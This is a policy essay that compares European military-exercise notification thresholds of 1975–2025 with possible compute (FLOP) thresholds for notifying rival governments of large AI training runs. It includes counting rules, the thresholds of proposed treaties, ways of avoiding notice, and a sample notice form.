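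Total FLOP is still the better main count, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should end up about as capable whether its developer uses them in one month or in four. Concentration mattered more with troops, since a neighbour had good reason to fear 40,000 soldiers in one place at once and much less reason to fear 5,000 at a time.

Troops and tanks were also separate things to count, whereas a run's speed and its total are linked by time. Erben and colleagues give a top speed of close to 10^15 FLOP/s for the Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, when it works with 16-bit numbers. They put the share of top speed that language-model training reaches at 20% to 60%. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs:

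100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day

A cluster with a top speed of about 10^20 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed, reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29. At 20% of top speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 58 days, and at 60% it would take 19. Software that works with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's top speed, so it could halve these times. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever the number format, because two models trained with the same total FLOP in different formats differ only marginally in ability.

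Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in 2024, provides a check on this calculation. The run used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. With the chips at 40% of their top speed, that would take 67 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say is usual for leading models.

The example above is already old, since the first cluster of 100,000 H100s, xAI's in Memphis, came online in July 2024. The largest developers now build sites that draw roughly a gigawatt of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined speed of 10,000 H100s, so a gigawatt supplies about a million. A site of that size would perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day if it did nothing but train. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^26 in under three days and 10^27 in about 29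 days. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the real times could be shorter.

One H100 at 40% of its top speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, so any FLOP threshold translates into a number of chips running for a month.

A rule could copy the 1986 "or" and require notice whenever a run crossed either a speed or a total. But an hour-long test on the whole gigawatt site would then require notice, because it would cross any plausible speed threshold despite using only about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would be better to follow the 1986 rule about arriving forces. A government could announce a new cluster once, when its top speed passes a set figure, and then announce each large run by its total FLOP. The United States briefly had a similar domestic rule for clusters. According to Erben and colleagues, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters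 above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s.

A developer can estimate total FLOP either from the chips or from the size of the model and its training text, but neither method is as exact as a headcount. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size in 1986 would have left a state unsure whether 13,000 troops were really 9,000 or 18,000. They recommend reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. Some borderline cases would remain, but a developer near the threshold would find it harder to pick the more convenient method.

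### What counts as one run

Applying EU law already requires deciding which computation belongs to a model, because the law's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount used in training. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the test must cover more than updates to the parameters. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search possible continuations and only about 10^11 to learn from the result. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Such a rule would also miss the computation that language models use to generate their many attempts during reinforcement learning. The 1986 negotiators dealt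 with a comparable problem by writing "including support troops" into the count.

The proposal leaves out abandoned training branches and any data that a developer could reuse to train other models. This makes some sense for a law about products on the market, but it works less well for notice between rivals.

The proposal would require no notice of a failed run of 10^26 FLOP, because the run contributed nothing to a finished model. But until it fails, such a run is the same activity as a successful one, and neither the developer nor a rival watching the data centre can know at the start that it will fail. The proposal also counts only work towards a "final deployed model", which would leave out models that developers keep for their own use. A notice rule should cover the computation whether or not anyone releases the result.

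A March 2026 item in *Our latest work*, a listing from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' computing spending on research and development. A rule about single runs would leave most of the rest unannounced, much as the Stockholm Document's phrase "in the field" left out headquarters exercises. But if every small experiment counted toward the total, large developers would have to give notice of nearly everything they do, and readers would learn very little from the notices.

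It is harder to decide whether to count synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model generates to train another. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists it among the things that improve a model before release. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when it is reusable, partly because nobody can measure it consistently. A developer may generate ten answers or a hundred for each one it keeps. The rule on aircraft offers a compromise, in which generating data would never trigger a notice, but any notice sent for other reasons would have to mention it above a certain amount.

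Another difficulty is how to count further training of an existing model. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for post-training, and another 5 × 10^25 six months later. If the threshold is 10^26 and the count includes the model's whole history, every later adjustment needs its own notice, even a customer's small one that uses 10^20 FLOP. If each phase counts separately, neither of the later ones needs notice, although either might make the model considerably more capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on post-training that improved its reasoning.

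It would help to borrow two requirements from the 1986 form, which had states give dates for each phase of an activity and explain how it related to other notifiable ones. A notice for a training run could list the planned post-training as a phase. A new notice, naming the earlier one, would be due when new computation on the same parameters reached, say, a fifth of all the computation used before. The later 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example would just qualify. The fraction is arbitrary, although Erben and colleagues use 20% for a related purpose, letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than that.

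A single run could be defined, for illustration, as all the computation that one developer, or several following one plan, intends to use to change the parameters of one model, plus the computation that produces training material from that model during training.

The phrase "one plan" serves the same purpose as "single operational command", and it matters when developers combine models. If a developer builds one model by combining ten, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, so the result would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way. If the ten were always parts of one plan, a notice rule should add them up, as the 1986 rule added up brigades from separate divisions.

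Some developers may stop training in separate runs and update a model continuously, which would leave no start date to announce. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to give notice should arise when a developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. The notice would then describe, for example, the next six months of training.

### Lower figures for runs of special concern

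The obvious AI counterpart to landings and parachute drops is a model trained on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins, which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such models can be useful at a much smaller size than general language models. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on such data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that some regulatory frameworks use 10^23 as a fixed threshold.

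Anyone watching from a ship or a satellite can recognise an amphibious landing, but outsiders can't tell whether a training run uses biological sequences because they don't see the training data. They may not see the run either, since about 100 H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a facility of that size fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. A rule about sequence data would also miss general language models, which learn a good deal of biology from ordinary text. The most feared activities were easy to see in 1986, whereas here they are the hardest to see, but a lower figure is probably still worth having because honest developers would follow it.

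A lower threshold could apply to certain training methods as well as certain subjects. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole.

### Thresholds in proposed agreements

No existing proposal sets a threshold above which rivals would notify each other of training runs, but several set thresholds for banning or supervising runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that they generally set lower thresholds than the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP that lawmakers had chosen. Miotti and Wasil proposed 10^21 FLOP in 2023, which one H100 can perform in a month. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25. A draft treaty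 by Tolga Bilge would have reserved training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibited it above 2.5 × 10^25.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, four of which give figures. One is the draft treaty above, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

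| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Separate thresholds for processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

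The four drafts set different limits on training compute above which a run would be banned, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would need monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft but would be allowed without it under the other three. Llama 3.1 405B would be banned under Scher and colleagues' draft and Al Ramiah's, and would need a licence under the other two.

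A limit on computing speed can be stricter than the limit on total computation set alongside it. If Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s applies to training clusters, it rules out the 16,384 chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B, even though that run used less than a twentieth of the permitted total of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach that total. Under Aguirre's speed limit, which is ten times higher, it would take about four months at full speed, or nine and a half months at 40% of full speed. Setting both limits therefore sets a minimum duration for the largest legal run, and anyone who does so should check that it is the duration they intended.

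Few developers publish the FLOP they use, so it is hard to say how many models each total would catch today. The research group Epoch AI infers some of these figures by looking for models that score at least as well on standard tests as the weakest model known to have used more than 10^25. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, gave a range of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections cover notable, publicly documented models, so they leave out secret runs and many obscure ones.

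For a notice rule, 10^26 FLOP seems a sensible starting threshold. About thirty models in roughly two years would mean about as many notices as the 36 that Blackwill and Legro counted from the Warsaw Pact in 1987 and 1988, a number foreign ministries were able to read. Erben and colleagues also recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because they think the lower one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s reach in a month, would cover a great deal of university research. But a gigawatt site can perform 10^26 FLOP in three or four days, so the threshold would soon need revising.

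### Spending, power and measured ability

Governments could count spending instead of computation. It is the most familiar alternative, and developers know their budgets in advance. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. They also report that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so after three years a fixed sum would pay for roughly two and a half times as much training. Accountants would have to agree on whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Agreement would be harder between rival governments, because a state-owned data centre may charge its users prices far from market rates.

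One advantage of counting electricity is that outsiders can partly check it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis in which satellite images reliably revealed data centres above 10 megawatts but missed smaller ones. This can help in choosing a threshold for clusters, because a state could not expect a rival to verify much below 10 megawatts, or about 10^19 FLOP/s, from space. But power use reflects a site's size and reveals little about what the site does, and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. Power use is therefore a good way to check a declared cluster but a poor way to define a training run.

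Model size is another candidate, and PauseAI includes the number of parameters in its threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report the objection that parameter count mostly rises and falls with computation, which is easier to monitor. The quantity and quality of training data would be more informative in principle, but there is no standard way to measure them.

Governments want to know what a model will be able to do, but tests of that come too late for advance notice. The tests are also imperfect, because scores change with the wording of the questions and a developer can deliberately train a model to score badly. PauseAI's threshold also covers models that their developers expect to be more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, though the group concedes that this is hard to predict.

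Computation is easier to forecast, because the developer has already decided most of the things that determine it. The least certain factor is the share of their top speed that the chips will reach, but even hardware failures change the total little. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced that share by about 1%.

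A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its average error, which scaling laws predict. Erben and colleagues find that computation is not a reliable guide to how well a model does on any particular task. Later training can also change a model's abilities with little extra computation. Erben and colleagues describe a small model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 45% on a set of school mathematics problems, and 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much computation as the original run. A notice sent before the original run could have stated its size accurately without helping to predict either score.

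## How thresholds are avoided and how they go out of date

A threshold such as 13,000 troops or 10^26 FLOP can stop working because people avoid it or because it goes out of date. People can avoid giving notice by lying about the size of an activity or by making it smaller. A threshold goes out of date when activities that matter fall below it, or routine ones rise above it, without anyone trying to avoid it. The European rules had all of these problems, and outsiders often couldn't tell which one they were seeing.

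### Soyuz-81 and the 25,000 threshold

The Warsaw Pact gave no notice of Soyuz-81 in the spring of 1981, saying that the exercise stayed below the Helsinki threshold of 25,000 troops. This may have been true. *Report, Discussion with Supreme Commander of the Combined Military Forces* (1981), a top-secret account written for the East German leadership, calls Soyuz-81 a "command staff exercise", which suggests that mainly headquarters were practising, as in the earlier Soyuz exercises.

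NATO privately came close to accepting the excuse. Its confidential *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), which covered the seven months to 1 May 1981, found no sign of major manoeuvres in Eastern Europe. It said that, on the available evidence, the Soviet Union had not needed to announce its military activities around Poland. But it also described these activities as an implicit violation of the Final Act's principles against threatening force and interfering in other states' affairs.

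If NATO was right, Moscow put pressure on Poland without breaking the notification rule. A threshold of 25,000 troops would catch preparations for an invasion, but a government can frighten a neighbour by moving far fewer. The threshold was too high, and more honest reporting would not have solved that.

### Calling an exercise something else

American officials also looked for ways around the Helsinki rules. Unredacted cites declassified cables showing that the State and Defense Departments began doing so immediately after the United States signed the Final Act. They hoped to avoid announcing exercises including Reforger, the yearly reinforcement of NATO from the United States. The label "movement", which may explain the missing notice of 1983, came out of this search. The Final Act set a size and a deadline for announcing major manoeuvres but not for movements.

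The Stockholm negotiators closed this gap in 1986 by requiring notice whenever 13,000 or more troops arrived from outside Europe. A similar gap remained for Soviet troop rotations. Twice a year the Soviet Union sent new conscripts to Eastern Europe and brought others home, a rotation that Blackwill and Legro put at about 125,000 soldiers, or three times as many as NATO's largest reinforcement exercises moved. The new soldiers did not travel in formal units or bring heavy equipment, so the Soviet Union did not have to give notice. Western governments worried that the Soviet Union could use a rotation to add troops secretly, because they found it hard to tell quickly whether the outgoing soldiers had left.

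Neither example involved a false number. Each government relied on a definition that left out something its rivals cared about.

### The smaller exercises of 1987

The most detailed accusation of avoidance came from a Czechoslovak general, Frank, in *Zkušenosti z výsledků účasti československých pozorovatelů na cvičeních NATO*, a 1988 article on what his country's observers had learned at NATO exercises. He wrote that NATO had looked for ways around the Stockholm Document in its first year. By his count, the number of NATO exercises large enough to need notice fell from 30 in 1986 to 17 in the plans for 1987. He called this a fall of more than half, but it is 43%.

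He described several ways in which NATO states had done this:

- The West German army held more of its divisional exercises with 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers. It had run seven above 13,000 in 1986 and planned four for 1987.
- Italy abolished the divisional level in its army and decided to hold no field exercises above brigade level.
- The Netherlands and Belgium halved the frequency of their corps exercises, to one every four or five years.
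- Planners merged several exercises into one. Certain Strike, the large exercise of autumn 1987, took in a Dutch and a West German division that would otherwise have trained separately.
- The United States, West Germany, Britain and France reduced some exercises during the year. Neutral Switzerland brought all of its planned exercises below the threshold.

Frank was a Warsaw Pact officer writing for other officers, and his comparison is shaky. The 25,000-troop threshold still applied in 1986, and NATO made only 69 announcements in the whole Helsinki period, so the figure of 30 is probably the Pact's own estimate of how many exercises would have qualified under the new rules. The 17 came from lists that NATO governments had sent out, so part of the fall may be due to the difference in method. Lachowski, who corrected the lists for later changes, counts 21 NATO exercises in 1987.

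Western sources confirm that exercises were getting smaller, but for other reasons and mostly somewhat later. Blackwill and Legro report that the West German army planned to cut its exercises of brigade size or larger from 21 in 1987 to fewer than ten in 1990. They link the cuts to public anger after two military air crashes in West Germany in 1988 and to a belief that the Soviet threat was fading. *U.S. Scales Down NATO War Game as European Tensions Ease*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes NATO's commander, General John Galvin, as saying "we over-exercise" and calling simulators "the wave of the future". These sources don't confirm Frank's figure of 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers or prove that anyone chose that size to avoid giving notice.

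The Warsaw Pact had the same opportunity. A Soviet or allied division had 11,500 to 12,500 soldiers, so the Pact could exercise a whole division without announcing it. Blackwill and Legro could not determine how often it did. Asked about this period in the British Parliament, the defence minister answered that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the Stockholm Document (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1989). That was probably correct however often the Pact exercised single divisions, because an exercise of 12,000 soldiers was below the 13,000-soldier threshold and did not have to be announced.

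### Whether smaller exercises were a failure

Shrinking an exercise differs from lying about it because the neighbours face fewer soldiers. The Stockholm Document was meant to reduce the fear of surprise attack, and 12,000 soldiers assembled for a week are less alarming than 30,000. If the duty to admit observers persuaded generals to train in smaller groups, it mildly limited troop concentrations, something the negotiators had been unable to agree to do directly.

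Frank's best argument against this is that small exercises add up. He found that no NATO exercise of 1987 was threatening by itself. But NATO held most of them in September and October, and by his count they brought nearly 250,000 personnel and 2,700 tanks close to the borders of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Blackwill and Legro say NATO chose those months to avoid damaging crops in a densely populated country. Even so, a neighbouring state would have been right to consider the total.

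The neighbours also lost information, since nobody had to announce the smaller exercises or invite observers to them. Shrinking the exercises in 1987 was probably still a net gain, because the danger of an exercise depended largely on how many troops were in one place. That became less true as armies learned to do more with fewer soldiers.

### How the states moved the threshold

The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990*, the first successor to the Stockholm Document, kept the same notification threshold. East European and neutral states wanted it lower, partly because they feared a security vacuum east of NATO. NATO governments replied that a much lower threshold would interfere with everyday training and that notice should concern only threats "of military significance". In 1992 the states compromised by lowering the thresholds for giving notice and inviting observers by roughly a quarter to a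 third, and in 1994 they added armoured vehicles and artillery to the count.

The numbers below come from Lachowski, and cover NATO, the Warsaw Pact or its former members, and the neutral states together.

| Rules in force | Notice required from | Observers required from | Notifiable exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1987–90 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 17,000 troops | 48, 39, 27, 10 |
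| Vienna Document 1990, 1991–92 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 5, 6 |
| Vienna Document 1992, 1993–94 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 4, 8 |
| Vienna Document 1994, 1995–99 | Also 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Also 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 5, 3, 4, 7, 4 |
| Vienna Document 1999, 2000–03 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 7, 1, 3, 1 |

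Lowering the threshold did not reverse the fall in notices. The Cold War had ended, governments had less money and fewer soldiers, and they increasingly trained commanders with computer simulations. Lachowski writes that armies had also become more effective, so that by 2004 they could achieve their most important goals with forces below the thresholds. By then, most states were reporting each year that they had nothing to announce. This could happen without any state evading the rule. Lachowski takes the decline as a sign of a more peaceful Europe, but also as evidence that the thresholds no longer fitted the way armies trained.

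### The Zapad exercises

Russia's large western exercises, called Zapad ("West"), again raised the question of whether states report their exercises honestly. Lachowski reports that Zapad-99 simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, allegedly with up to 50,000 troops from five military districts. Germany asked for an explanation, and Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the levels that required notice.

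In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for the exercise Zapad-2017, which was above the threshold for notice, still 9,000, but 300 below the 13,000 threshold for observers. *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary by Igor Sutyagin for the London defence institute RUSI, published just before the exercise began, reports much higher estimates. The Polish General Staff believed that Russia had mobilised about 100,000 troops, Lithuania said 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000.

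Sutyagin reached his estimate of 65,000 to 70,000 troops in stages. He began with Russia's notifications of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles under a separate arms treaty and matched the equipment to known units. Russia had declared 2,500 soldiers for the part of the exercise on Russian soil, but the equipment corresponded to units with about 4,700. Correcting that figure alone raised the total from 12,700 to 14,900, enough to require observers. He then added a tank division of about 9,600 soldiers that was reportedly on its way to Belarus, citing an order for 4,162 railway carriages, compared with 125 in 2015. Most of the remainder, about 41,000 troops, belonged to formations that he expected to take part unannounced.

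These steps are not equally strong. The figure of 14,900 relies mostly on what Russia had reported, although it appears to assume that the units came at full strength. The much higher total holds only if the unannounced formations were part of Zapad, since the rule counts troops in a single activity under a single command. A government can hold several exercises at once, call them separate and leave its critics to prove otherwise. The dispute was partly about a false number and partly about what counts as a single activity. Estimates ranged from five to nineteen times the declared figure.

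Before Zapad-2025, Belarus announced more than 13,000 troops, then said it would cut the number by almost half and move the main activities away from its western border. Foreign observers, including American officers, attended the exercise that September. President Putin then said that 100,000 soldiers had taken part across all the training grounds. Belarus's figure and Putin's may both have been accurate, because the first covered only the part in Belarus. A neighbour looking only at the part nearest its border would have seen a lawful reduction, although the whole exercise, at the size Putin gave, was far above any threshold.

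### The same pressures on a FLOP threshold

Rival governments have not agreed on a threshold above which they would notify each other of training runs, so there is no record of how they would avoid one. Thresholds in existing law, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, require developers to notify a regulator, not a rival state. Developers could avoid a threshold in ways that roughly resemble the European cases. They could divide work among several runs that each stay below it. They could put more effort into post-training, or have the finished model use more computation on each answer. They could also train an older model further.

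These are all ordinary ways of building AI systems. A developer that improves an old model is usually trying to save money, much as NATO generals who used simulators were usually trying to train officers cheaply. A rival would therefore struggle to tell avoidance from good engineering, and the effect on the notices would be the same in either case.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how a more capable model can fall below a threshold without any attempt at avoidance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published either figure, so this is an inference. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests. If governments had set a threshold at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.5, they would have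 received notice of that model but not of GPT-5.

A rival can't treat a smaller training run as a gain in safety, because a developer that uses less computation may end up with a more capable model. By contrast, an army that assembles 12,000 soldiers for an exercise instead of 30,000 has less force in the field.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a threshold equal to today's largest run will be a fifth of the largest run in one year and a twenty-fifth in two. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore bring more notices every year, many about runs that had become routine, whereas European foreign ministries ended up receiving almost none.

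Meanwhile, developers need less computation to reach any given level of ability. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and it covers better model designs, training methods and use of data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take between about 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

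| Computation needed halves every | Improvement per year | FLOP for the same performance after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 |

An earlier measurement, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI in 2020, gave a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using results from 2012 to 2023, so their figures mostly leave out what post-training has added since. Nobody knows precisely how fast a FLOP threshold goes out of date, but even at the slowest rate in the table, developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP models with less than 10^26 FLOP within months.

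Governments would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of notices manageable, but lower it to keep hearing about models of a given ability.

### Counting all the phases together

The simplest remedy is to add up the computation used in every phase of training a model, along the lines of the definition of a run suggested earlier. This covers work split among several runs, as long as the developer honestly reports that they belong to one plan. It also includes post-training, so GPT-5 would have been judged on its pre-training and post-training together.

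Epoch AI thinks that even the combined total for GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Counting all the computation used in training corrects an incomplete measurement, but it doesn't account for better methods that achieve more with a smaller total, or for computation used after training, which no longer changes the model.

If a developer starts from a model that another company has published, the count should in principle include the original training. Few developers publish their totals, though, so the new developer may have to guess.

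The rule could also adapt Frank's sum of all the autumn exercises. Alongside individual notices, a government could report the total computation its developers had used in the past three months on all runs above a low threshold. A large total with few individual notices would prompt a rival to ask how the work was divided. The low threshold would mean more record-keeping for companies, but it wouldn't overwhelm foreign ministries with paperwork.

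### Revising the threshold on a schedule

The states in Europe could change their thresholds by agreement, and they did so once, in 1992, when they lowered the 1986 figures. They adopted new versions of the Vienna Document in 1994, 1999 and 2011, but the 1992 troop thresholds still applied to the Zapad-2017 exercise.

The need for consensus was the obstacle to updating the rules. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed a notification threshold of 5,000 troops or 150 tanks, because smaller exercises and peacekeeping operations had replaced the manoeuvres of the Cold War. Ukraine wanted lower thresholds for observers. Russia asked for rules on naval exercises, which the United States had long opposed. The 1999 document included none of these proposals. A scheduled review lets every state raise its own demands, and any state can block the result.

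AI would leave much less time to revise a threshold. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would become more than 15,000 times larger in six years, the time between the Stockholm Document and the first reduction of its threshold. A better arrangement would change the threshold automatically, for example by multiplying it by an agreed factor every January unless all the parties chose a different one. If they disagreed, the threshold would still change on schedule. The states would still have to agree at the outset whether it should rise with the size of runs or fall with algorithmic progress.

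### Setting the threshold relative to the largest runs

Lachowski lists several proposals from the 1990s that would have tied the European rules to proportions instead of fixed numbers. One would have required observers whenever an exercise involved a given share of a state's forces, such as 10 to 15 per cent. Another would have required every state to announce its largest exercise of the year, even if it was below the threshold. The states adopted neither, but in 2003 Turkey began announcing its largest exercise voluntarily.

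A relative threshold might require notice of any training run that uses at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run declared in the previous year. Fixing the reference figure once a year would let developers know in advance whether they had to give notice. The threshold would keep the number of notices fairly steady as computation grew. It would probably also have covered GPT-5, unless OpenAI used less than a tenth of the computation it had used for GPT-4.5.

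The reference figure has to be accurate, however. A state that hid its largest run would lower the figure for everyone, and a state that exaggerated the size of its run would raise the figure and release its rivals from giving notice. A rule based on each state's own total would be harder to manipulate in this way, but it would give a small country's modest run the same importance as a very large American or Chinese one.

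A relative threshold also rises with the largest runs, so it stops covering models with older abilities. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the threshold would be 25 times higher after two years. A model as capable as those that first met the threshold would need an eighth of the original computation, which is a two-hundredth of the new threshold. This doesn't matter much to a government that wants to know whether a rival is about to pull ahead, because it mainly wants to hear about the largest runs. For a government worried about dangerous abilities becoming cheap and widespread, it makes the rule nearly useless. The lower fixed thresholds for runs on biological data would suit that government better, although they would also need to fall over time.

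The proposal that each state announce its largest activity is less ambitious but would rarely go out of date. The European draft included a minimum size so that a state would not have to announce the movements of a company of soldiers. A rule for AI could also set a minimum of, say, 10^25 FLOP. Each government with a significant AI industry would then send at least one notice a year, even if methods changed so much that no run crossed the main threshold.

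The Vienna Document of 1990 also has a safeguard with no numerical threshold. A state worried about unusual and unscheduled military activity elsewhere can ask for an explanation, must receive a reply within 48 hours, and can then demand a meeting. A similar right for training runs would let a government ask about suspected runs of any size, including several small ones that looked like parts of a larger plan. The reply could still be unhelpful, like the one Germany received about Zapad-99.

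## Forty-two days' notice

The state hosting a large exercise had to send the 42-day notice, even if none of its own soldiers took part. It sent the notice through diplomatic channels in an agreed form. A similar form for training runs would be fairly easy to draft, but it would be harder to decide which day to count back from.

### What the 1986 form contained

Paragraphs 34 to 37 of the text that the CSCE adopted divide the form into four parts:

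- general information, meaning the exercise's name and purpose, the states involved, the level of command in charge, and the start and end dates
- forces, meaning the troops and battle tanks from each state, the number and type of divisions, and totals for artillery, helicopters and vehicle-mounted anti-tank missile launchers
- area and timetable, meaning a map area with coordinates, and the dates, places and tactical purpose of each phase, from the first transfers of troops to their recovery afterwards
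- links, meaning any changes from the annual calendar and any connection with other notifiable activities

Some entries depended on the kind of activity. For a landing, the state named the ports where the troops would embark. For forces arriving from outside Europe, it gave the coordinates of the arrival points.

A reader could work out from this roughly how much force would be where, and on which dates. The form left out how well trained the soldiers were, what their weapons could do and which war plan they were rehearsing. Armies guard those details closely, and a neighbour worried about surprise attack could manage without them.

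### The same form for a training run

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things that AI companies could tell the public or their own governments before a large run. Three of them have close counterparts in the 1986 form: the dates, the expected computation and the location of the cluster.

A full form might cover a run that Larkfield, an invented American company, plans to start on 1 March 2027. Larkfield's cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The US government would have to send the notice by 18 January.

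| Field, with its 1986 counterpart | Entry for the invented run | What a rival learns | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (name of the exercise) | Larkfield 7 | A label to use in later questions | Nothing, if the product has another name |
| Purpose (general purpose) | General language model for sale | Little, because it can't check | A hint about its next product |
| States involved (same) | United States only | Which governments to ask | Secrecy about foreign partners |
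| Body in charge (level of command) | Larkfield's chief executive, no government customer | Whether a ministry or an army claims a part in the run | Secrecy about customers |
| Dates (same) | 1 March to 13 June 2027 | When a finished model could exist | Competitors can time their releases |
| Total computation (troops) | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | The rough scale and cost | A figure it usually keeps private |
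| Chips (divisions) | One cluster of 100,000, half of it in the second phase | How much hardware the company can commit to one run | Its efficiency, which a reader can calculate |
| Training data of special concern (landings and drops) | No biological sequences | Whether the run is of a kind it particularly fears | Very little |
| Generated data (aircraft sorties) | 4 × 10^25 FLOP, before the run | A part of the preparation that the total omits | A hint about its methods |
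| Site (map area) | Coordinates of one data centre in Ohio | Where to point a satellite | Some protection against spies and saboteurs |
| Phases (same) | Pre-training to 14 May, 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP; post-training from 15 May, 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | When a usable model first exists | How it divides its effort |
| Changes from the calendar (same) | Calendar entry was 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from April | That the plan grew and moved forward | A sign of haste or of good early results |
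| Related activities (same) | None; the model starts from scratch | Which notices belong together | Links between its products |

Several of these entries can be checked against one another. Pre-training on 100,000 chips for 75 days would come to about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP at top speed, so the declared 2.6 × 10^26 means that the chips average 40% of top speed. If Larkfield had declared a total of only 10^26 FLOP for the same chips and dates, the figure would be about 13%, well below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider normal. Sutyagin similarly used Russia's equipment figures to test its troop numbers for Zapad-2017. A company could also falsify the chips and the dates, but all the false figures would have to be consistent with a building that satellites can photograph.

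This check also lets a competitor learn the 40%, which reveals something about the quality of Larkfield's engineering. Giving the number of chips as a wide range would protect the company but make the check nearly useless.

Larkfield would probably object most to the dates and the total. Belfield expects companies to treat both as commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to infer costs and abilities and change their own release plans. He suggests giving sensitive details only to trusted recipients, such as a company's home government. That isn't possible when the recipient is a rival government, which could pass the dates to its own companies.

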